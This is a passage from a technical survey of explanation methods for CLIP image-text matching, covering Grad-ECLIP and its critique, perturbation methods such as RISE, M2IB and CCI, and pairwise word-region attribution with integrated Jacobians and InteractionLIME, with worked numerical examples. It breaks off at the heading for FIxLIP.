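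### Why a map for "cat" can light up a dog

All these methods depend on the caption through the text vector, and the text vectors of different words have much in common. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, compared the vectors for the 1,000 category names of ImageNet, a standard image collection. The average cosine was 0.59, and none of the 499,500 pairs had a cosine of zero. If θ is the angle between the vectors for "cat" and "dog", the "cat" vector splits into a part that points towards "dog" and a remainder r:

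$$t_{\text{cat}}=\cos\theta\;t_{\text{dog}}+r$$

If a method's map is linear in the text vector, the map splits in the same way. For a photo of a dog, the "cat" map then contains a weaker copy of the "dog" map.

Bilgiç and colleagues call the result a hallucinated explanation. Their algebra holds for linear methods, but it doesn't prove that the map will highlight the dog, because the map of the remainder could be negative there and cancel the copy. ReLU also breaks the linearity, so the algebra is only approximate for most real methods.

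Such a map also probably describes the model correctly. The matching score is itself linear in the text vector, so the dog does add to the photograph's score for "cat". A faithful map should show that, although it will mislead anyone who wants to know where the cat is. To avoid this, Bilgiç and colleagues remove whatever the text vector shares with a list of distracting words before making the map. The cleaned map explains a different score from the one CLIP gave the caption, but it comes closer to showing what in the picture suggests a cat in particular.

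### How Grad-ECLIP derives its map

Zhao and colleagues designed Grad-ECLIP specifically for CLIP and first presented it in *Gradient-based Visual Explanation for Transformer-based CLIP* (2024). Their derivation starts from the fact that each attention step adds its output to the class token's existing vector. Let x₀ be the class token's starting value, o_l the output that layer l's attention step adds to it, and P the final projection. The image vector is then approximately a sum over the 12 layers:

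$$F_I\approx P(x_0)+P(o_1)+P(o_2)+\dots+P(o_{12})$$

The sum is approximate because it treats everything after the attention steps as linear and has no separate term for the feed-forward networks. Taking the dot product with the text vector splits the matching score into one part per layer.

For images, Grad-ECLIP uses only the last layer. Its attention output o is the sum of the value vectors v, each multiplied by the class token's attention weight a:

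$$o=\sum_i a_i v_i$$

The next step approximates the score as a weighted sum of the numbers, or channels, in o. Zhao and colleagues choose the weights so that the approximation has the same slope as the real score, which makes each weight a gradient:

$$S\approx\sum_c w_c\,o_c,\qquad w_c=\frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}$$

Putting the formula for o into this sum gives every patch its own term. Grad-ECLIP takes that term as the patch's importance, with λ in place of the attention weight a:

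$$H_i=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big)$$

Suppose there were only two channels, with weights of 0.4 and −0.2. A frisbee patch with values of 1 and 0.5 would have a weighted sum of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, which would be multiplied by the patch's λ. A lawn patch with values of 0.2 and 1 would have a weighted sum of 0.08 − 0.2 = −0.12, which the ReLU would set to zero.

The terms match the score's slope but don't necessarily add up to the score, so they are best read as relative importance. Like a raw attention map, the resulting map also leaves out information that passed between patches in earlier layers. When Zhao and colleagues included more layers, the image maps became noisier and did worse in their faithfulness tests. For captions, the last eight layers worked best.

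Zhao and colleagues replaced a with λ because they found that softmax made the weights so sparse that the map looked like raw attention. They argue that important information may lie in places that softmax suppresses, so they skip the softmax and rescale the products of query and keys to run from 0 to 1. If three patches had scaled products of 8, 6 and 2, softmax would give them weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, while rescaling would give 1, 0.67 and 0. Without any spatial weights, the maps had more noise in the background and near the edges of objects.

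### One attention head in place of twelve

Grad-ECLIP also changes the model itself. The last layer of ViT-B/16 has 12 heads, each with its own 64 channels and its own softmax. To make the map, Zhao and colleagues run this layer with a single head that covers all 768 channels.

Their reason comes from comparing example maps. With the original 12 heads, the map for "dog" or "car" also highlighted some of the surrounding context, and the heads' individual maps highlighted different regions. They infer that the separate heads help CLIP encode context, while a single softmax over all channels selects the most important information and keeps the map on the named object.

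That is a good reason if the aim is to find the object, but a weak one if it is to explain the score. CLIP has 12 heads in that layer, and if they gather context, context may well affect the match. A map from the single-head version might leave out the lawn even where CLIP used it as evidence for a dog. The same caution applies to Grad-ECLIP's evidence that CLIP gives more weight to the frisbee than to the dog.

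Cui and Fan (2026), in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, measured what the change does to CLIP. They took two photographs with matching captions and scored all four combinations, with the cosine multiplied by 100:

| | Photo A, caption A | Photo B, caption B | Photo B, caption A | Photo A, caption B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 29.10 | 35.06 | 16.26 | 14.11 |
| Single head in the last image layer | 17.55 | 17.50 | 22.53 | 15.71 |

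Both correct pairs lost much of their score, and the altered model scored the wrong caption higher for photo B. Cui and Fan also classified 10,000 images from ImageNet-V2, a newer test set with the same 1,000 categories as ImageNet. The original model classified 55.90% of them correctly, and the altered model 2.22%. Changing the last eight layers of the text encoder, as Grad-ECLIP does to explain captions, lowered accuracy to 31.29%. The altered model therefore almost certainly matches images and captions far worse than CLIP does.

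From this, Cui and Fan argue that an explanation should be faithful to the original model. They note that some other methods also explain a substitute model but train it to behave like the original, whereas Grad-ECLIP reuses the old weights without retraining. They add that Grad-ECLIP would necessarily give the original and altered models exactly the same map, because it converts the original into the altered model before it starts. Since one model is right 56% of the time and the other 2%, identical explanations miss something important about at least one of them.

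The maps may still have some value. The change affects only the last layer. That layer still receives the same input, so the value vectors in the formula are CLIP's own, but its attention output changes, and with it the point at which Grad-ECLIP computes the gradients. Cui and Fan's own results suggest that the maps retain some information about the original model. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet images, removing the 10% of pixels that Grad-ECLIP ranked highest reduced accuracy from 70.9% to 51.6%. The starting accuracy shows that they ran this test on the original CLIP. Grad-ECLIP also did best overall in Zhao and colleagues' own tests of this kind. They do not appear to have published a reply to the critique.

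### The same map from attention gradients

Cui and Fan also prove that Grad-ECLIP is less distinct from attention-based methods than it seems. Since o is the sum of the value vectors multiplied by their attention weights, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i}=\sum_c\frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}\,v_{ic}=\sum_c w_c\,v_{ic}$$

The right-hand side is Grad-ECLIP's formula without λ, so the method is equivalent to taking the gradient of the score with respect to each attention weight and multiplying it by λ. Cui and Fan call this version Attention-ECLIP. In their tests, its results differed only slightly from Grad-ECLIP's, and they attribute the differences to rounding, randomness and details of the code.

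The proof is sound, and it makes the methods easier to compare. Setting λ to the real attention weight gives GAME's product for the last layer, and setting it to 1 for every patch gives the gradient alone, as in LeGrad. Grad-ECLIP lies between the two. The equivalence weakens the claim that Grad-ECLIP is a new kind of method, but it is not evidence that its maps are inaccurate.

It also suggests a way to compute this part of Grad-ECLIP on the unaltered CLIP. In a layer with 12 heads, the same identity holds inside each head, and adding up the heads gives the same sum over all 768 channels. The resulting maps would probably show more context, as Zhao and colleagues' 12-head examples did.

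### Does a weak model need a weak map?

Cui and Fan's other principle is that an explanation should align with the model's performance. The altered CLIP scored each photograph and its caption as only a weak match, yet its Grad-ECLIP maps looked very good. They consider this unreasonable. They explain that a gradient marks where more attention would raise the score, so a map that plays down the actual attention weights mostly shows where the model should look.

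To illustrate this, they adjusted only the last layer's attention weights in the altered model, step by step, to raise the score. As the score rose, the map of attention times gradient improved. Grad-ECLIP's λ stayed the same because it depends on the queries and keys rather than on the adjusted weights. The demonstration makes their meaning clear, but it uses very few examples.

The principle is harder to accept than the demand for faithfulness to the original model. A map usually looks good when it covers the named object, but a model can use the right patches and still produce a poor score. A model can also correctly recognize a boat mainly from the water around it, and a faithful map of that model would look bad. Most maps are also rescaled to the same range, so they show which patches matter relative to one another, not how strong the match is. Cui and Fan's description of the gradient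 is more useful than the principle, and it applies even more strongly to LeGrad, which leaves out the attention weights.

### Can the loosened weights reverse the order of patches?

Cui and Fan's last objection is that Grad-ECLIP's λ can change which of two patches counts for more. Their example has a query q = [1, 0] and two keys, k₁ = [0.8, 0.6] and k₂ = [1.414, 1.414]. The dot products are

$$q\cdot k_1=0.8,\qquad q\cdot k_2=1.414$$

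so ordinary attention favours k₂. As Cui and Fan set out the algorithm, however, Grad-ECLIP first scales the query and the keys to length one, a step that is missing from Zhao and colleagues' published formula. The key k₁ already has length 1, while k₂ has length 2. The comparison therefore becomes one of cosines:

$$\cos(q,k_1)=0.8,\qquad \cos(q,k_2)\approx0.707$$

Now k₁ has the higher result. Rescaling the two results to run from 0 to 1 gives 1 for k₁ and 0 for k₂. Cui and Fan print 8.60 for k₁, but this rescaling can't produce a number above 1. Their arithmetic slip doesn't affect the order.

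The reversal comes entirely from scaling the vectors to length one. The formula as Zhao and colleagues published it instead rescales the numbers to run from 0 to 1, which never changes their order, so k₂ would still score higher. The example proves that a reversal is possible, but its vectors are invented, so it can't show how often CLIP's real keys differ enough in length to cause one.

The evidence on whether λ helps is mixed. Zhao and colleagues tested the maps on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and found that they did slightly better with the loosened weights than without them. Cui and Fan found the opposite on their 1,000 images. Removing the top 10% of pixels lowered accuracy to 49.1% without the weights and to 51.6% with them, and accuracy stayed lower without them at every later step. When they deleted words from captions instead, the version with the weights did better.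 Cui and Fan removed pixels in steps of 10% and Zhao and colleagues in steps of 0.5%, so the disagreement may come from the tests as much as from the maps.

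## How does hiding parts of the image show what the score depends on?

Perturbation methods hide part of the image, run the encoder again and record the new matching score. This measures the effect of a large change directly instead of estimating it from a gradient. gScoreCAM is one of these methods, and it uses the encoder's channels to choose regions. Others choose regions at random or by grouping similar patches, and some hide features inside the encoder instead of pixels.

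### RISE: averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, darken random parts of an image thousands of times and score every version. A pixel's importance is the average score of the versions in which it was visible. With x for the image, M for a random mask and s for the score, the importance of pixel i is

$$S_i=\mathbb{E}\big[s(x\odot M)\mid M_i=1\big]\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M_i]}\sum_{n=1}^{N}s\big(x\odot M^{(n)}\big)\,M^{(n)}_i$$

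where N is the number of masks. Suppose four masked copies of the dog photograph score 0.28, 0.26, 0.22 and 0.20, and the frisbee is visible only in the first two. Its pixels get a value of 0.27. A piece of lawn that is visible only in the first and last copies gets 0.24.

To make a mask, RISE switches each cell of a 7-by-7 grid on or off with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image, and shifts it by a random number of pixels. The smooth enlargement leaves some pixels partly darkened, so *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the sum is exactly an average over visible cases only if this step is ignored. Masking every pixel independently would require many more samples, and scattered pixel changes can make a model's output change sharply. However, the coarse grid limits the detail. Each cell is 32 pixels wide and covers about four ViT-B/16 patches, nearly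 all of a five-patch frisbee.

Petsiuk and colleagues designed RISE for image classifiers. When one network predicted a cow in a photograph of sheep, RISE's map for "cow" highlighted the single black sheep. RISE uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any architecture and can serve as a control for methods that read a model's internal values. If such a method is no more faithful than RISE, reading those values has not helped. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as a control, with 4,000 masks per image.

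The maps can be noisy. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, and some maps still had bright spots in the background. The noise is probably worse with CLIP, because its cosines vary over a narrow range. If every masked copy scored 0.25, the correct map would be flat. But some pixels would be visible more often than others by chance, and the formula divides each pixel's total by its expected number of appearances instead of the actual number. With 4,000 on-or-off masks, a pixel's count typically differs from the expected 2,000 by about 32. That shifts its value by about 0.004, which could be as large as the effect of a small frisbee. Dividing by the actual count would remove this error.

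Zhao and colleagues compared methods on CLIP by eye and judged RISE the worst. RISE did better in a numerical test by Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*. They multiplied 2,000 images by their maps, which darkens the parts that a map ranks low, and measured how far the matching score fell. The average fall was 1.12% for RISE, 1.63% for GAME and 4.96% for Grad-CAM. The test somewhat favours RISE, which builds its maps by scoring images darkened in much the same way.

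### M2IB: adding noise to features

Wang and colleagues' own method, M2IB (multi-modal information bottleneck), searches for the smallest amount of information that still lets the image match the caption. It takes the features f that come out of one layer of the image encoder and mixes them with random noise ε:

$$Z=m\odot f+\sigma\,(1-m)\odot\varepsilon$$

Each entry of m lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the feature passes through unchanged, and at 0 only noise remains. M2IB then adjusts m to make the following quantity as large as possible:

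$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(g(Z),F_T\big)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Z\mid x)\,\big\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

Here g is the rest of the encoder, so the first term is the matching score after noise is added. The second term, a KL divergence, penalizes keeping information by measuring how far the noisy features are from pure noise. For a feature with a value of 1 and σ = 1, the penalty is 0 when m is 0, about 0.44 when m is 0.5 and about 2.2 when m is 0.9. A feature is worth keeping only if it raises the score enough to offset its penalty. Patches whose features are kept appear bright on the map.

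M2IB repeats this search for every image-caption pair. For each pair, Wang and colleagues make ten copies and take ten optimization steps, keeping CLIP's weights fixed. The same procedure in the text encoder gives a map over the words.

Three settings affect the result. The factor β controls the penalty on information that passes through. If it is too small, nearly everything passes, and if it is too large, noise replaces nearly everything. The noise level σ has a related effect, because very weak noise barely disturbs the features. The third setting is the layer where the noise is added. Noise in an early layer prevents the encoder from forming useful features, while noise in a late layer has less influence on the output. A late layer also makes locations less certain, since the patches have exchanged information by then.

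Wang and colleagues compared 27 combinations of these settings. They hid the image regions that each map marked as brightest, fine-tuned CLIP on the altered images, and measured how much higher its loss was than after fine-tuning on intact images. On web images, the increase ranged from 5.63% to 12.72%, with larger increases indicating better maps. The choice of settings therefore matters a good deal, and Zhao and colleagues object that this limits the method's practical use.

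The size of the bright area on an M2IB map also depends partly on β, so its edge doesn't mark where the evidence ends. In Wang and colleagues' examples for "sea" and "bridge", M2IB marked only a fraction of the object. They suggest that CLIP relied on only a few patterns there, but they also report that a smaller β enlarges the area.

### Cluster-based Concept Importance

Random masks cut across objects, and M2IB treats each feature separately. Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), which Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026), in *Concept Regions Matter*, introduced, first divides the image into regions of similar content. The steps are as follows:

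1. Run the image through CLIP and collect the vectors of its patches.
2. Sort these vectors into K groups with K-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest group average and then recalculates the averages. Agarwal and colleagues use K = 7.
3. Block attention to one group of patches and compute the new matching score.
4. Subtract the new score from the original one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each group, and divide every drop by the sum of all the drops.

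To block attention, CCI replaces the query-key products for the chosen patches with −∞ just before the softmax. The softmax then gives those patches zero weight and scales up the other weights so that they sum to one. For example, if three patches had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first would change the weights to 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

With s for the original score and s_k for the score when cluster k is hidden, the weight of the cluster is

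$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}(s-s_j)}$$

Every patch in the cluster gets this value. Suppose K-means divides the dog photograph into just three clusters and the original score is 0.30:

| Hidden cluster | Patches | New score | Drop | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 40 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| Frisbee | 5 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Background | 151 | 0.31 | −0.01 | −0.1 |

Dividing each drop by their sum, 0.10, gives the weights in the last column. The background's weight is negative because the caption matched the image slightly better with the background hidden.

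The dog is the brightest region on this map, but it is also eight times the size of the frisbee. Hiding the dog lowers the score by 0.002 per patch, while hiding the frisbee lowers it by 0.006 per patch. The score therefore depends more on the dog when comparing whole objects, but more on the frisbee when comparing equal areas.

The division can also mislead. Drops of 0.008, 0.003 and −0.001 would produce the same map as the drops in the table, although they are a tenth of the size. If the negative drops outweigh the positive ones, the signs flip. Drops of 0.02, −0.01 and −0.03 add up to −0.02 and give weights of −1, 0.5 and 1.5, so the region that hurt the match most would look the most important. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values would prevent the flip. When using CCI, it helps to look at the drops as well as the map.

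K-means doesn't use the caption, so the regions are the same for every caption and only their weights change. If the frisbee falls into the same cluster as the dog's white fur, no caption can separate them. The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* reports that CCI's results in deletion tests were stable for K from 3 to 10, while the running time grew with K. But those results are averages over many images, so a small object in one picture could still move to a different cluster when K changes.

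### Where CCI blocks attention

In their main paper, Agarwal and colleagues apply the block in every layer and every head. They say it is meant to stop the class token from gathering information from the cluster, but their formula blocks every other token as well. Otherwise, the dog's information could reach the class token through a neighbouring patch. With these paths blocked, the class token ends up with the same vector as if the dog's patch tokens had never entered the encoder.

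The supplement instead describes masking only in the final layer, and gives this as a reason CCI doesn't need K + 1 complete passes. A workshop version by Agarwal and colleagues again specifies masking in every layer and head. It isn't clear which of the two procedures produced the published maps.

The difference could be large. The class token may have picked up information about the dog in any of the 11 layers before the last, and other patches may hold some too. Blocking that starts at the last layer would leave this information in place, so a small drop in the score wouldn't show that the dog was unimportant. CCI did better than earlier methods in deletion and insertion tests, which is evidence for its maps but doesn't establish what the drops measure.

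### What takes the place of the hidden part?

No method can remove a region without affecting the rest of the computation. A black rectangle adds a new shape to the picture. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas, which a classifier may mistake for a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred area from its surroundings, so the score may stay high even though the region matters. The outline of the hidden area can also reveal what was there, for example when the blacked-out area is exactly the shape of a dog. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that, for this reason, replaces hidden pixels with a noisy average of their neighbours.

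The colour that replaces hidden pixels depends on whether they are set to zero before or after preprocessing. CLIP's preprocessing subtracts an average colour from every pixel. Pixels set to zero before this step become black, but pixels set to zero after it take on that average colour, a dull grey. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) notes more generally that masking after preprocessing amounts to filling the hidden region with a constant image.

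Agarwal and colleagues criticize hiding parts of an image with black patches, noise or blur because the explanation then depends on the replacement. They argue that blocking attention avoids this and preserves the input distribution, meaning that the encoder still receives an ordinary photograph. The pixels are unchanged, but CLIP learned to combine all 196 patches and may behave oddly when forty are missing inside the encoder. M2IB's noise has the same drawback, since it creates features that no photograph would produce.

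High-norm background tokens could cause a problem, because CLIP relies on having them somewhere. If CCI blocks a cluster of sky that contains them, the score may fall because the class token loses the information about the dog that they stored. Blocking from the first layer might let the encoder build such tokens elsewhere, but blocking only in the last layer would be too late.

With all these replacements, it would help to also measure the drop in score for an unrelated caption. Hiding a region might lower the score for almost any caption, just because the altered image looks less like a normal photograph. If hiding the dog lowers the score by 0.08 for the real caption and by 0.07 for "a red car", most of the drop has little to do with dogs. CCI as published measures the drop for one caption only.

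### Evidence that two regions share

Hiding one region at a time can miss evidence that appears twice. For example, a photograph of two dogs might score 0.30 with the caption "a photo of a dog". Hiding either dog alone lowers the score by only 0.01, to 0.29, but hiding both lowers it by 0.12, to 0.18. Conversely, if a caption needs both a dog and a frisbee, hiding either one may remove most of the match, and the two separate drops will then add up to more than the drop from hiding both.

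RISE handles the two dogs better because it hides about half the image at a time, so some masks cover both. If each dog is visible half the time, independently of the other, the average score is 0.295 when a given dog is visible and 0.235 when it isn't. The difference of 0.06 is half the effect of hiding both dogs, which seems a fair share for each.

In Wang and colleagues' examples, M2IB marked every occurrence of an object, so it doesn't always drop duplicates. It might still drop the second dog here, since that dog adds little to the score and M2IB penalizes the information it keeps. The same penalty could help explain why it marked only part of the sea.

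Clustering partly protects CCI when regions share evidence, because two similar dogs will often fall into the same cluster and be hidden together. It doesn't help when the regions look different, as with a boat and the water around it. Hiding the clusters in every combination would address this directly. Seven clusters have only 128 combinations, whereas 196 separate patches have about 10⁵⁹. A suitably weighted average of a cluster's effect over these combinations gives its Shapley value, which is its share of the joint result under a rule from game theory. Some methods extend this idea to hiding words and patches together.

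### How long the maps take

Zhao and colleagues timed several methods on the same RTX 3090 graphics card. Grad-ECLIP took 0.0165 seconds per image, M2IB 0.58 seconds and RISE 6.24 seconds. At those speeds, the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet would take about 14 minutes, 8 hours and 3.6 days, respectively. Zhao and colleagues left perturbation methods such as RISE out of their numerical comparisons partly because they are so slow, so there is less evidence on how faithful RISE is for CLIP than there is for the faster methods.

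Wang and colleagues found a smaller gap on different hardware. M2IB took 1.2 seconds to produce a map of the image and a map of the caption, and RISE took 7.8 seconds. M2IB needed 100 forward passes and RISE about 2,300. Using fewer masks would make RISE faster, but using a quarter as many would roughly double the sampling noise.

CCI should be much faster than either. With seven clusters, blocking every layer takes eight passes through the image encoder. Zhao and colleagues' raw attention map, which needs a single pass through CLIP, took 0.0117 seconds, so eight passes would take about a tenth of a second on their GPU, plus the time for clustering. Running all 128 combinations of clusters would take about 1.5 seconds, a quarter of the time RISE takes.

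## Which words were matched with which regions?

A salience map for "a dog is playing with a frisbee" might highlight the patches that show the frisbee. CLIP may have matched them with the word "frisbee", but "dog" or "playing" could also have made them important. The methods described so far can't show which word did, because they use the caption as one finished text vector. Some of them also produce a map over the words, but it doesn't show which patches made each word important. For a caption of ten text tokens, the two maps hold 196 + 10 = 206 numbers, too few to give each of the 196 × 10 = 1,960 pairs of a patch and a token its own score.

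Running CLIP again with "frisbee" as the whole caption would give a map for that word. But that map would explain the score for the one-word caption, not the full sentence, where the word may affect the score differently.

The matching score is a product of two encodings, so a patch's contribution depends on the caption and a word's depends on the image. Second-order methods therefore divide the score among pairs of inputs, while first-order methods divide it among single inputs.

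### Dividing the score among pairs

Moeller and colleagues derive a second-order method for any differentiable dual encoder. They begin with two reference inputs that should carry no information: a black image r_a, and a caption r_b made only of padding, the filler tokens that bring captions to a fixed length. With f(a, b) for the score of image a and caption b, they take a difference of four scores:

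$$D=f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)$$

This subtracts the caption's score with a black image and the image's score with a blank caption. The last term corrects for subtracting the shared blank level twice. The remainder depends on having both the real image and the real caption.

A change in a function equals the integral of its derivative. Applying this rule once for the image and once for the caption turns D into a double integral, summed over image features i and text features j:

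$$D=\sum_{i,j}\int_{r_b}^{b}\!\int_{r_a}^{a}\frac{\partial^2 f(x,y)}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j}\,dx_i\,dy_j$$

In a dual encoder, f(x, y) = g(x)·h(y), with g for the image encoder and h for the text encoder. The mixed derivative is therefore a product of two factors, one that depends only on the image and one that depends only on the text, and the double integral separates:

$$D=\sum_{i,j}\left(\int_{r_a}^{a}\frac{\partial g(x)}{\partial x_i}\,dx_i\right)\cdot\left(\int_{r_b}^{b}\frac{\partial h(y)}{\partial y_j}\,dy_j\right)$$

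This step would fail for a model in which image and text tokens attend to each other.

Each integral follows a straight line from the reference to the real input. For the image, the line is x(α) = r_a + α(a − r_a), with α running from 0 to 1, and the integral becomes

$$(a-r_a)_i\,J^a_i,\qquad J^a_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial g(x(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\approx\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial g(x(n/N))}{\partial x_i}$$

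A Jacobian is the table of gradients for a function with several outputs, here the 512 numbers of the image vector. Because J^a averages this table along the line, Moeller and colleagues call it an integrated Jacobian. They use N = 50 steps. Unlike a single gradient, the average covers the whole change from a blank input to the real one. The caption has its own integrated Jacobian, J^b, and the attribution to a pair of features is

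$$A_{ij}=\big[(a-r_a)_i\,J^a_i\big]\cdot\big[(b-r_b)_j\,J^b_j\big]$$

Each patch and each text token has hundreds of features, and summing the entries for all of them gives one number for each pair of a patch and a token. In effect, the method subtracts the vectors of the blank inputs, then splits the image vector into one part per patch and the text vector into one part per token. Each number is the dot product of a patch's part and a token's part.

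A user can select the column for "frisbee" and display it as a map of the image, or select the patches inside a box and see which words they matched. Adding up all the columns gives a map for the whole caption.

### What a whole-caption map hides

A small linear example shows what this sum leaves out. Suppose the image has a dog feature of 0.8 and a frisbee feature of 0.6, while the caption has 0.6 for "dog" and 0.8 for "frisbee". The reference inputs are zero. Both encoders are linear, so their Jacobians are constant and combine into a single interaction matrix M:

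$$s=a^{\top}Mb,\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.2\\-0.2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each pair contributes the product of its image feature, its entry in M, and its text feature. For example, the dog region and the word "dog" contribute 0.8 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.48.

| | "dog" | "frisbee" | Sum over words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog region | 0.48 | −0.128 | 0.352 |
| Frisbee region | −0.072 | 0.48 | 0.408 |
| Sum over regions | 0.408 | 0.352 | 0.76 |

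The values for the four word-region pairs add up to the score, 0.76. A map for the whole caption would show only the last column, where both regions are positive, leaving out the negative value each region has with the other's word.

That map would also make the frisbee look more important than the dog, although each region matches its own word equally well. The difference comes entirely from the negative pairs, because "frisbee" lowers the dog region's value more than "dog" lowers the frisbee region's. An object other than the caption's subject may therefore look bright on an ordinary map because of negative pairs, even if it matches its word no better than the subject does.

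Even the two first-order maps together aren't enough to recover the table. Pair values of 0.2, 0.152, 0.208 and 0.2, in the same order, would give the same sums, but with no negative values and almost no preference for the right word.

### What if the blank inputs don't score zero?

The table adds up to D, apart from a small numerical error. To treat it as a division of the matching score itself, Moeller and colleagues assume that all three scores involving a reference input are close to zero:

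$$f(r_a,b)\approx f(a,r_b)\approx f(r_a,r_b)\approx 0\quad\Rightarrow\quad f(a,b)\approx\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}$$

This is doubtful for CLIP. In Cui and Fan's test, two photographs still scored 0.14 and 0.16 when paired with each other's captions. If a real pair scored 0.30 and every pair with a blank input scored 0.15, the table would add up to 0.30 − 0.15 − 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.15, half the real pair's score.

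Earlier work gives the assumption some support. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which attributions that relied on the assumption agreed very well with exact ones. However, that study tested encoders that compare two texts, so it doesn't establish that CLIP gives a black image and a caption a score near zero.

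The table would still be useful if the assumption failed. D may even be the more informative quantity, because CLIP's training loss doesn't depend on any amount that all scores share. But the signs would need to be read differently. A negative entry means that the pair lowers the score relative to the blank inputs, so a different reference image could make a slightly negative entry positive.

The choice of layer also affects the result. Moeller and colleagues usually attribute the score to the second-to-last hidden representations of both encoders, because attributing it to the raw inputs takes much more computation. By that layer, each token's representation includes information from other tokens, so the column for "frisbee" may include some of the effect of "dog". The class token also contains information from other tokens, and any share of the score attributed to it can't be shown on a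 grid of patches.

### Does CLIP tell two named objects apart?

To test how common negative pairs are, Moeller and colleagues selected COCO images with at least two kinds of object, each of which appeared exactly once. They summed the attributions between each object's word and its own box, and between the word and another object's box. The total for the word's own box was positive in 97.1% of cases. The total for the other object's box was negative in 65.6% of cases, and in 70.1% after they fine-tuned the model on COCO.

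Moeller and colleagues conclude that CLIP can penalize mismatches as well as reward matches. This fits CLIP's training, which pushes the model to lower the scores of wrong captions. But in about a third of cases the wrong object did not count against the word, and they often saw positive values for objects that tend to appear together. The percentages count only whether values were positive or negative, so they don't show how large the penalties were.

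The second test changed the caption by replacing one object with another plausible one, such as "cat" for "dog". The resulting hard negative caption is still an ordinary sentence, which avoids the unnatural inputs created by hiding parts of an image. Moeller and colleagues annotated about 100 COCO pairs by hand and generated others from the HNC (Hard Negative Captions) dataset with a simple template. They compared the attribution between the original word and the object's box with the attribution between the replacement word and the same box.

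| | Matching score fell | Attribution to the box fell |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| HNC | 89.1% | 74.1% |

The COCO result suggests that the table usually shows which part of the match the wrong word breaks. It is less reliable on HNC, where the score fell but the attribution did not in at least 15% of pairs. For those pairs, the table must show the drop under other patches or words, or not show it at all.

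Shankar and colleagues used integrated Jacobians to compare CLIP with human eye movements. In a 1999 experiment by Altmann and Kamide, people who heard "the boy will eat" looked at a cake in the picture before anyone mentioned it. When the verb was "move", which suited every object shown, they had no such preference. Shankar and colleagues added up the columns of the table word by word for the 18 original pictures. In all four CLIP models they tried, "eat the" favoured the cake more than "move the" did, by between 0.23 and 0.32 on a scale where the attributions for the whole image add up to 1.

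An ordinary map couldn't show this link between a verb and an object. But the link is weaker evidence that CLIP anticipates the noun, because Shankar and colleagues computed every table from the complete sentence. The column for "eat" depends on how the final text vector uses that word, and the later word "cake" can affect that use.

They also set all negative attributions to zero because researchers generally consider them unreliable, and this gave better results than keeping them. This casts some doubt on Moeller and colleagues' finding about penalties, which depends on negative values. The hard negative captions are better evidence for that finding, because there the wrong word lowers the matching score itself.

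### Interaction-CAM and InteractionLIME

*Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis, 2022) introduced Interaction-CAM for models that compare two images. Like Grad-CAM, it adds up weighted channels. A channel gets a high weight if it is active in both images and has similar gradients in both. The method produces one map per image rather than a table of pairs. The original version couldn't run unchanged on ViT-B/16 because it multiplies matching channels, and the image encoder has 768 channels while the text encoder has 512.

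Moeller and colleagues compare their method with a simpler formula that they call equivalent to Interaction-CAM. It is their own formula with zero references and a single step:

$$A_{ij}=\left(a_i\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial a_i}\right)\cdot\left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial b_j}\,b_j\right)$$

The simplified formula only partly resembles Sammani and colleagues' method, since it has no separate terms for joint activity and similar gradients. On COCO, with OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the highest point on a word's map fell inside the object's box 79.0% of the time with the longer, 50-step calculation and 54.6% of the time with the simplified formula. In a test that removed the highest-ranked patches first, the simplified formula did slightly worse than a random order.

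InteractionLIME, from Joukovsky, Sammani and Deligiannis (2023), in *Model-agnostic visual explanations via approximate bilinear models*, uses no gradients. It hides random patches and words, records CLIP's score for each altered pair, and fits a simple formula to the results:

$$\varphi(z^a,z^b)=\sum_{i,j}z^a_i\,W_{ij}\,z^b_j+c$$

Here z is 1 for a visible patch or word and 0 for a hidden one. W_ij contributes to the score only when patch i and word j are both visible, so W is the table of attributions. The fit gives more weight to altered pairs that are closer to the original. When no words are visible, the formula gives the score c whatever the image shows, which resembles Moeller and colleagues' assumption about blank inputs.

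Moeller and colleagues had to reimplement the method because the code wasn't available. Their reimplementation ranked words about as well as their own method did, and slightly better on one of the two models in their summary. It did much worse on images, where its highest point fell inside the box only 34.9% of the time. They suggest that a caption's few tokens are easier to estimate than an image's many patches. Their setup supports this explanation, because with 196 patches and ten tokens W has 1,960 entries, and they fitted it to 1,000 altered pairs. A larger sample might have narrowed the gap, so the result is stronger evidence against using so few pairs than against the method itself.

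### FIxLIP: patches and words as players in a game

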